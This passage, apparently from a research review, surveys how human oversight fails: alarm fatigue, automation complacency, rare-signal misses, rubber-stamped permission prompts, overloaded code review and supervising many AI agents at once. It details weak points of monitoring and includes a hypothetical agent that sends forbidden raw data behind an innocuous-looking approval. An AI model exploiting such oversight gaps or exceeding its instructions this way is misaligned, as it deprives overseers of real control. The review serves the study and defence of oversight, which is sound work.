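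That drop mostly follows from the base rate. The average scores imply that people in the group with fewer false alarms escalated about 78% of real attacks and 28% of false alarms. If they had behaved the same way with 7 real alarms and 43 false ones, their precision would have been about 31%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think false alarms damaged people's judgement.

The study's clearer result was that people who saw more false alarms spent longer on each alarm, an average of 21.4 seconds compared with 15.6 seconds in the other group, so they seem to have checked more carefully. But the task typically lasted less than 20 minutes, and participants received no feedback on whether they were right, so they had little chance to learn that checking was useless. A nurse, by contrast, finds out whether an alarm was false within seconds of entering the room.

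### Alarm floods

A chemical plant or refinery may have few alarms for hours and then many at once. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) takes its definition of an alarm flood from two widely used guides, the ANSI/ISA-18.2 standard and EEMUA 191. A flood begins when alarms arrive faster than an operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The guidance recommends about one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation, on the reasoning that an operator needs that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. It also recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day.

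Many plants have had far more alarms than these targets allow. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendation of 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. The recommended peak was 10 alarms in ten minutes, but the power industry's peak was 350, or one every 1.7 seconds. The target for normal operation is achievable, though, since *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles met it.

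The threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes is partly a convention. In an experiment described in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, more than 30 students on a pipeline simulator performed almost identically at rates from one to ten alarms in ten minutes. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, which may describe the same experiment, found a significant difference only at 20. Professional operators managed still more. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, they took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate tested and almost 26 at the highest. A queue began to form at 30 alarms in ten minutes, as expected, since that rate leaves only 20 seconds for each alarm. A real fault may take much longer to diagnose than a simulated one, which is a reason to keep the lower limit.

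An alarm flood is primarily a problem of overload, and would overwhelm even a new operator who had not yet learned to distrust alarms. But alarm fatigue can make it worse. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who hear too many alarms in normal operation stop believing them and get into the habit of ignoring them. During a flood, operators are likely to stop using the alarms and look for the cause another way, just when the alarms should be most useful.

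### Automation that is nearly always right

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the opposite problem in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they do not practise, so operators must handle the hardest situations with weakened skills. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot watch for rare faults for long, as Mackworth had shown. If designers add an alarm to detect these faults, somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

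*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. People without flying experience steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulator while automation corrected faults shown on the engine gauges. They had to step in when it missed one. The automation corrected a constant share of faults for some participants, either 87.5% or about 56%, and alternated between the two rates every ten minutes for others. Participants caught about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but about 33% when it was constant.

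The average reliability was the same in both arrangements, so how often a check finds a failure cannot be the whole explanation. People seem to check less when a machine's performance is predictable, even if it is mediocre. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch and detected failures well whether or not the reliability was constant, so competing work is part of the problem. Conklin and colleagues similarly report from later research that complacency grows under a heavy workload and when reliability stays constant. A programmer who writes code while an agent works also has competing work, and a long run of similar, successful tasks may make the agent seem more predictable than it is.

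Reduced checking also leaves people unprepared to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. People who had relied on full automation had poorer situation awareness and took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from doing a task to watching it. If they are right, telling overseers to watch more closely would only partly solve the problem.

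Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine instead of the evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* People with an automated aid responded to about 59% of the events it failed to mention, compared with 97% for people working without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong recommendations even though reliable gauges contradicted them. When a usually reliable aid fails, people can therefore perform worse than they would without it, but the aid could still improve overall performance if failures are rare enough.

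Drivers of partly automated cars have to monitor automation, as operators do. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people to watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in which the car drove itself. As the drive went on, drivers' detection of hazards fell steeply and their responses slowed. They also found the monitoring demanding and stressful. This was a vigilance decrement more than complacency, since watching for hazards was their assigned task. On a real road, drivers can also look at their phones, and they have little reason not to when the car has handled every previous journey.

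*Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, studied drivers who had a virtual meeting as a second task. How they looked at the meeting was the main physiological predictor of their vigilance. When they had to take over, they responded significantly faster to an emergency-style warning than to a less urgent one. Such a warning helps only if the car detects that the driver must take over, whereas the drivers in Greenlee's study had to find the hazards themselves. If urgent warnings become common and are usually unnecessary, drivers may learn to discount them, as nurses do.

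### Rare signals in visual search

People can miss things because they are rare, even when no machine gives them advice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and become more inclined to answer "no", much like an overseer whose criterion has risen.

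Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their previous answer and found that they no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. This suggested that people had seen the rare targets but had already pressed the usual key out of habit. Wolfe's group later found that with harder images, people still missed rare targets more often even when they could correct themselves, so hasty keypresses probably explain only some of the misses.

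Evidence from professionals is mixed. *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur et al., 2003) varied the share of chest images showing an abnormality between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested a lower prevalence by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a separate session, where half of the cases had cancer. The clinic and the test session differed in other ways, including who read the images, so prevalence may not account for the whole difference. Still, the clinic is more like most oversight than Gur's laboratory was, because signals were very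 rare and the readers were doing their ordinary work.

Security work shows a similar pattern. A 2018 study by Sawyer and Hancock, cited in the intrusion-alarm paper, found that people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer. The effect appeared when only 1% of the emails were malicious, which may explain why a group with 14% real alarms showed no significant loss. When threats are rare, people also see fewer examples to learn from. In a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, people trained on a stream with 52% real threats later caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms on the same test than people trained on one with 12%.

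### When it is reasonable to check less

Neville Moray argued, against much of the research on complacency, that a missed fault does not prove the overseer was careless. Even someone who divides their attention optimally among several tasks will be looking elsewhere when some faults occur. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than they should have.

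One simple standard is that a check is worthwhile if

chance of a fault × harm prevented > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes two minutes and always finds the fault, and missing a fault leads to 100 hours of repair work. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of a fault is above 1 in 3,000. Only about 4% of the alarms from the detector described earlier are real, but each check still saves about four hours on average, so ignoring the alarms would be a serious error. For a nurse, a check may mean two minutes away from a sicker patient, which could justify waiting even when the chance of a real problem is higher.

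Ignoring alarms selectively is also reasonable if something distinguishes the harmless ones. For example, an analyst can reasonably dismiss a database alarm after matching it to a furniture order, but an analyst who dismisses every such alarm from that customer is no longer checking for attacks on its database. Conklin and colleagues say that an operator can rationally conclude from a history of false alarms that a display is noise, but that this conclusion is catastrophic when a real threat appears.

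People can easily overestimate how much reliable automation's good record proves. If a machine makes a fault in 1% of its outputs, an overseer who checks 300 outputs still has about a 5% chance of finding no faults. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1 in 3,000, the overseer would need to check about 9,000 outputs without finding a fault. These figures assume that the overseer notices every fault in the outputs checked. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants recognised only 30 of 71 faults in an agent's code. At that rate, the overseer would need to check more than 21,000 outputs without finding a fault.

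Outputs that nobody checked are not evidence that the automation is reliable, unless a fault would have become obvious anyway. A programmer who approves 500 commands unread and notices no harm may feel that the agent is reliable, but some damage might not show for months. Seeded tests can provide better evidence, because the tester planted the fault and knows it is there. A record of past performance also becomes less useful when the developer updates the model or the user gives it a different kind of task.

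Finally, these calculations assume that faults do not depend on what the overseer checks. An attacker who knows which alerts a security team ignores can choose a method that triggers only those. The team's experience would then be a poor guide to the risk, however many alerts it had investigated.

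## Reviewing and approving the actions of AI agents

A person overseeing an AI agent may have to review a plan before the work starts, a permission prompt before each risky command, a running record of the agent's steps, and the changed files with a summary at the end. These materials differ in how much they reveal and how carefully people read them.

### What the reviewer sees

Most permission prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Some only ask whether to allow "this action", without saying what the action is. Plans and diffs (views that mark what has changed in a file) give far more information, but products show them when users approve plans and file edits, and most approvals are for single commands.

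A user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves everything in the script, even though the command looks like a routine installation step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports from users whose agents had damaged files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. People who report damage are not a random sample of users, so these numbers don't show how often approval fails.

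Even an approval prompt that describes a command perfectly may not give the overseer enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To see the problem, the overseer has to remember both the original instruction and what went into the file several steps earlier.

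Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to show people this history. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt. The last two columns give sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the approval rates:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
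|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| User's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated directly | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People who saw more information were better at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones, and also more inclined to object. With only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best version, people let through almost a quarter of the forbidden requests, although these were as common as permitted ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

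Time is another obstacle. At 240 prompts a day, the short version would take about 65 minutes and the version with the log more than two and a half hours. Few programmers would accept that, since they use agents to save time.

A full record of an agent's work can also be too long to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

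In a later study with 12 people, the researchers tried a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), though a moderate gain could easily go undetected with so few people. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A list of sensible steps can reassure an overseer even when it contains no evidence that the agent carried them out correctly.

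### Anthropic's study of manual approval

In ordinary use, dangerous commands are rare and nobody warns the overseer that one is coming. Anthropic published an experiment on this situation in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not which behaviour they were studying. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

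Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Because the command was clearly dangerous, most testers who approved it probably either did not read it or did not think about it. An overseer who catches 80% of the dangerous commands they read would catch 13.6% overall if they read about one prompt in six, and 5% if they read about one in sixteen.

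The drop from 17% to 5% accounts for only about 4% of the misses, though it seems to support Anthropic's explanation, approval fatigue. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early rate, about 874 would still have approved the command, roughly 36 fewer than the 910 who did. Most testers who approved it would apparently have done so near the start as well, so rest breaks or shorter sessions could have prevented only a small share of the misses.

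The drop may not even show that individual testers became less careful, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the comparison is between different people. Suppose 60% of testers skim and block 5% of dangerous commands, while the other 40% read carefully and block 35%, for an overall rate of 17%. If the careful readers work too slowly to reach 50 prompts, only skimmers remain at that point, and the rate falls to 5% even though no tester has changed. A better test would plant several dangerous commands at random points in each session and compare each tester's responses over time.

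The setting was also artificial. Testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose if an agent damaged it, so they had less reason to read prompts than a developer whose agent can reach customer data. But they had spent at most one session with these prompts, whereas a developer may have approved thousands over several months. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The true rate in ordinary work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

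Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the same article to announce that an automated check would replace most prompts. The article omits how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers cannot calculate the testers' sensitivity or criterion from it. In an earlier article, Anthropic conceded that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment suggests that few people review that carefully, at least when working on a stranger's code.

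Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret, because careful and careless reviewers would both approve most prompts. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign of reflexive clicking. But if one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Distinguishing careful from careless review requires a seeded test, in which dangerous commands are planted deliberately.

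The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may well read plans more closely than commands, since a plan is in plain language and appears before they have turned to other work. However, rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different design, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command such as `npm test`. Researchers would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and commands to find out whether people review plans more carefully.

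Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost any program. At some point, 62% had bypassed permission checks or chosen not to see further prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

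Turning off prompts for harmless commands may be sensible, so these habits do not prove fatigue. But a rule created in a moment of impatience stays in force afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. A tool that learned from such approvals would keep allowing actions that the user had approved without paying attention.

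People sometimes do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or deny each of 18 actions proposed by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help plan a trip budget. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each action, so people can make useful decisions quickly.

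Yan's participants had several advantages. The prompts explained each action in plain language and named any recipient or amount of money. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, and participants had just answered questions about when an assistant should spend money, delete things or read private information. The unwanted actions also varied in how objectionable they were. For example, 88% of participants allowed the assistant to call the airport, but only 21% let it announce their travels publicly.

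Yan's experiment also gives some evidence on whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. Another 44 people saw only ten prompts because an automated check had allowed the other actions. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions. A third group of 35 set rules in advance and saw an average of about 11 prompts, but blocked about 40%. They had mostly told the assistant to ask first, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions it asked about. Yan recruited part of this group separately, which weakens the comparison. All three groups reported a similar sense of control.

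Shortening a list of 18 prompts therefore brought no visible benefit. This suggests that people who see fewer prompts will not automatically spend the time they save examining the rest. Approval fatigue could still occur in longer sessions, since a few minutes may be too short to produce it.

### Faults in work that looks finished

Someone reviewing completed code has more to examine than someone approving a single command, and usually has more time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants still resolved only 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). After each task, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement, and in 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained (79%), they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the fault and 4.12 when they had not, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would reveal very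 little about whether they had resolved it.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.14 for faults they caught and 3.49 for faults they missed. These ratings mainly helped to compare one person's tasks with each other, since someone who always claims to be thorough may not check more than a colleague who gives lower ratings.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which participants were also overconfident. The 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by an AI model. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true when the program reaches that point. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident in both cases. Adding explanations in ordinary language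 did not help overall.

People may become more careful after seeing an agent fail, then relax after a single success. In some of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's code failed the compulsory checks, so participants could see that it was wrong. When the next task contained a hidden fault, they resolved the fault in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one task with correct code came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9%).

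The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Six people produced all 11 results in the second group. Even if the results were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 41%, a range that includes the 39% average for all hidden faults. If the effect had merely worn off, people should also have returned to that average rather than fallen to 9%. Across all tasks, participants caught about the same share of hidden faults before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). The difference between 50% and 9% justifies a larger experiment but is too uncertain to guide the design of an oversight system.

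More data support the improvement over the session. Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They resolved 10 of 36 hidden faults (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but their checks were more often relevant and they recognised more of the faults. Any tiredness that built up evidently affected their performance less than learning did. Smartwatch measurements suggested that their arousal fell during the session while their detection improved.

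It is less clear what participants learned, because they all received the feedback and no comparison group had practice alone. One participant said that unexpectedly failing a task made them suspect a trap in the questions. Real overseers seldom get such a hint, because a fault they miss may not surface for months. Average confidence fell only from 4.17 to 4.09, so the feedback did not make people noticeably more doubtful about their own work.

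Skill with the programming language also seemed to matter. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who delegate a lot of work to agents may not become better at reviewing it.

Review can be very effective when errors are common. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, human checking cut clinically significant errors in the notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. With so many errors, reviewers had good reason to keep reading. Missing information may still be hard to notice, because nothing on the page is wrong. An overseer who reads an agent's summary has the same difficulty if the summary leaves out a failed step.

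### More output and less time

Checking an AI's work adds to the reviewer's load even when there is little to check. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance increased the workload of programmers trying to understand code, regardless of the code's length or their experience. They still had to understand the code themselves and also compare the assistant's output with their own understanding.

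*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which reviewers spent 5.5% longer on each review when they saw AI-written corrections next to the code, because they felt responsible for checking the corrections too. The extra time disappeared once the display collapsed the corrections by default. When reviewers are already working near capacity, a slowdown this small can double the time that code waits for review.

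The best evidence about volume comes from a mid-sized software company, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues can review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

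The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. On these figures, the number that no human reviewed increased roughly ninefold.

The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer continued to write about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This looks like a fixed amount of careful reviewing spread over a growing workload, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts for a reviewer with a congested queue. Tiredness may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the pattern. Some reviewers may also have approved without comment after reading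 carefully and finding nothing wrong.

He and colleagues found no measurable decline in quality, even though the load had doubled. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

The human reviewers may still have caught fewer faults than before. Automated AI review expanded from about 19% of pull requests to 84% over the same period and may have found faults that people missed. The AI tools may also have produced better code as new models came out. Reversals and quick fixes reflect only faults that somebody noticed, so security holes and hard-to-maintain code could accumulate without affecting either measure. Unlike Anthropic and Dissanayake's team, the company did not plant known faults, so nobody can tell from its records what share the reviewers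 caught.

Reviewers may treat AI-written code differently from place to place. At this company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. But *Let the Agent Do It?* cites work by Gao and colleagues in which pull requests with an AI co-author were merged faster and received fewer comments than those written only by humans.

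Reviewers' accounts of their own habits may not match what they do. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time they spend on them. Running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones, which would be a sensible response to code that reads well but may not work. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* describes eye-tracking research in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall, and their behaviour did not match their stated intentions.

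Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also reported more pressure to review quickly than before. One complained that leaders assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes and don't count the time for review. Some developers now submit AI-written changes that they cannot explain, so the reviewer has to work out what the code is for as well as whether it is correct.

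*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which reviewers found fewer defects in large changes, and others that link time pressure to hasty inspection and missed defects. There is much less direct evidence about AI-written code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its discussion of time pressure on a 2024 experiment with pathologists and acknowledges that this was not software review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists reviewer fatigue and automation bias among the subjects that need controlled and field studies.

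## Supervising several AI agents at once and the fatigue that follows

A programmer who gives an agent a task has nothing to do on it until the agent finishes or stops to ask for permission. Many use the time to start a second agent, then a third. The number of agents one person can keep running depends on how long each works alone and how much attention it needs when it stops.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed it in 2003 for people who control several robots. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. Then

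fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, is 12/3 + 1 = 5. While one agent works, the person has time to attend to the other four and returns to the first just as it stops.

If the person also needs 3 minutes to remember what each agent was doing, every interaction takes 6 minutes and fan-out drops from 5 to 3. Output drops even more, by half, because the agent that has the person's attention isn't working, so the number working at any moment falls from four to two.

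Even five agents is an optimistic estimate, because it leaves the person no spare time and assumes that the agents stop in turn. If the times vary at random, as in the simplest queue model, each agent waits an average of nearly 4 minutes for the person. With the same five agents, if the person needs 6 minutes for each, the average wait is about 13 minutes.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added such waits to the formula, including the time before an operator notices that a drone needs help. In their simulation, this cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Capacity still fell by 36% when the drones were automated enough that operators had to step in only for exceptions.

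### Where AI agents break the assumptions

The formula treats neglect time and interaction time as fixed and independent of each other. For AI agents they are neither, as some variations on the example show:

| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 |
| Agent works twice as fast | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 |
| Tasks are five times as long, with five times as much to review | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 |
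| Person skims instead of reviewing | 12 minutes | 30 seconds | 25 |

A faster agent lowers fan-out because it needs the person's attention again sooner. It also doesn't raise a fully occupied person's maximum output. If each interaction takes 3 minutes, the person can handle 20 an hour, and each one starts one piece of work however quickly the agent completes it.

Longer tasks raise fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, only if review time grows more slowly than the time the agent spends working. That may be true of a report with a short conclusion, but it is less likely for code that someone has to read line by line.

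The last row is the most worrying because a person can always supervise more agents by looking at each one less. A fan-out of 25 would then mean that 25 agents stay busy, whether or not anyone is catching their mistakes.

Neglect time is also harder to observe in an agent than in a robot. A neglected robot often stops or visibly drifts off course. A coding agent that has misunderstood its instructions can carry on for an hour and produce tidy work, so it may not ask for help until long after it stopped being safe to ignore. The formula also assumes that the machines don't affect each other, but two agents working on one project may edit the same file.

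Actual running times vary widely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time around the start of 2026, but roughly one run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. With 3-minute interactions, fan-out would be 1.25 for the typical run and 16 for a 45-minute run. A person supervising a typical agent therefore has no time for a second one, and an average over all runs would describe very few people's workload.

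### What a switch costs

The 3-minute figure for regaining context is an assumption. The measured effects of switching vary by task, from a delay of a fraction of a second to a noticeable rise in serious errors.

Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, had people alternate between classifying letters and classifying digits. People were slower just after a switch, even though they knew it was coming. The delay affected only the first item after the switch. Time to prepare shortened the delay, but a large part of it remained after 1.2 seconds. Such delays are too short to matter much to someone who reviews an agent's work every few minutes.

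Losing one's place is a more serious problem. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick interrupted people working through a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error did not increase. An overseer checking a long change could similarly answer another agent's prompt and return to the wrong file, believing they had already read the one they skipped.

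Interruptions can strain people without slowing them down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked people to answer a set of emails with or without interruptions. Interrupted participants finished faster and wrote answers of similar quality. But after only 20 minutes they reported more stress, frustration and effort, which would not have shown in their output.

In an earlier study by Mark and colleagues, office workers took about 25 minutes to return to an interrupted task. They spent most of that time on other work, so the figure measures how long the task sat unattended. The study is probably the source of the claim, often repeated in articles about interruptions, that people need more than 20 minutes to refocus. Using 25 minutes in the fan-out formula as the time needed to regain context would be a mistake.

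The best evidence of harm in real work comes from hospitals. In *Association of Interruptions with an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses giving 4,271 doses. Each interruption was associated with about 13% more clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. Nurses with complicated patients may get more interruptions and also make more errors, so interruptions may not explain all of the increase.

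### Experiments on divided supervision

Experiments with simulated drones come closer to the work of someone running several agents. In one, 131 psychology students supervised four drones for two hours. Automation analysed the drones' images and recommended an answer, which the students had to confirm or change within 20 or 30 seconds. In the harder task, they checked whether the automation had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph, and in the easier one, they checked its count of green diamonds on a map. The automation was right 60% of the time for about half of the students and 86.7% for the rest.

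With the less reliable automation, accuracy on the tank task held up for 45 minutes, then fell over the next hour to about two standard deviations below its starting level. It recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable automation, the drop was shorter and about half as large. Accuracy on the diamond task varied early on but held up much better in the second hour.

In classic vigilance tasks, most of the decline in performance comes in the first half-hour. Moving between several tasks may have delayed the decline in this study. The students' late recovery came when the map showed them that the drones were nearly at the end of their routes, which suggests that they were still able to do the task. Someone overseeing agents that send an endless stream of requests would have no approaching end to prompt a similar recovery.

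The job wasn't hard. Only about two tasks of any kind arrived each minute, and students rated their workload at 32 to 40 out of 100. Yet their engagement fell by 1.3 standard deviations, and after 45 minutes they let more images expire unanswered. Having fewer agents to supervise might therefore not have kept them attentive.

On the tank task, tired students accepted fewer of the automation's recommendations, although the researchers had expected them to accept more. They may have found it easier to ignore the automation than to keep judging how far to trust it. Changing a recommendation also took no more effort than confirming it. At a permission prompt, refusing usually makes more work than approving, so a tired programmer could well approve more requests. The students were not trained operators, and each saw only seven to nine images of each kind in each 15-minute period, so the exact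 shape of the decline is uncertain.

Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, studied a much faster pair of tasks. In their first experiment, they analysed data from 56 students, who used a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a moving target while watching letters on a second screen. They had to press a pedal for every letter except X, which appeared a fifth of the time.

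Over 12 minutes, the students kept pressing the pedal for about 98% of the letters that required it. But they also pressed it for about 29% of the Xs, and their responses slowed by about 6%, judging by the fitted trend. If pressing the pedal stands for approving a command and an X for a dangerous command, counting only the harmless commands would make the students' record look excellent and miss the dangerous ones they approved.

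The students had wrongly pressed for about 22% of the Xs when they did the letter task alone. Rann and Almor warn against reading much into that difference, because everyone did the single task first and could have been tired by the second session. They conclude that overload, underload and shifting priorities all contribute when people do two tasks at once.

### Managing agents at Anthropic

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 the agents in Anthropic employees' interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. This doesn't mean that the average employee supervises six agents, because the agents' hours include those of subagents, which other agents start (Park, 2026, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the report). Anthropic also calculated the ratio by assuming that employees work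 40 hours a week.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. The agent in the earlier example, which works for 12 minutes and needs 3 minutes of attention, would wait 80% of the time only if one person were serving 20 agents without a pause. A simpler explanation is that people were often doing something else. Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that measuring agents' idle time by the clock counts a person who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck.

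Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This gap matters because fan-out is only worth maximising if idle agents are expensive. When missing a fault does far more harm than leaving an agent idle, a sensible overseer will let agents wait.

The report also estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

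| Department | Hours to read a week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

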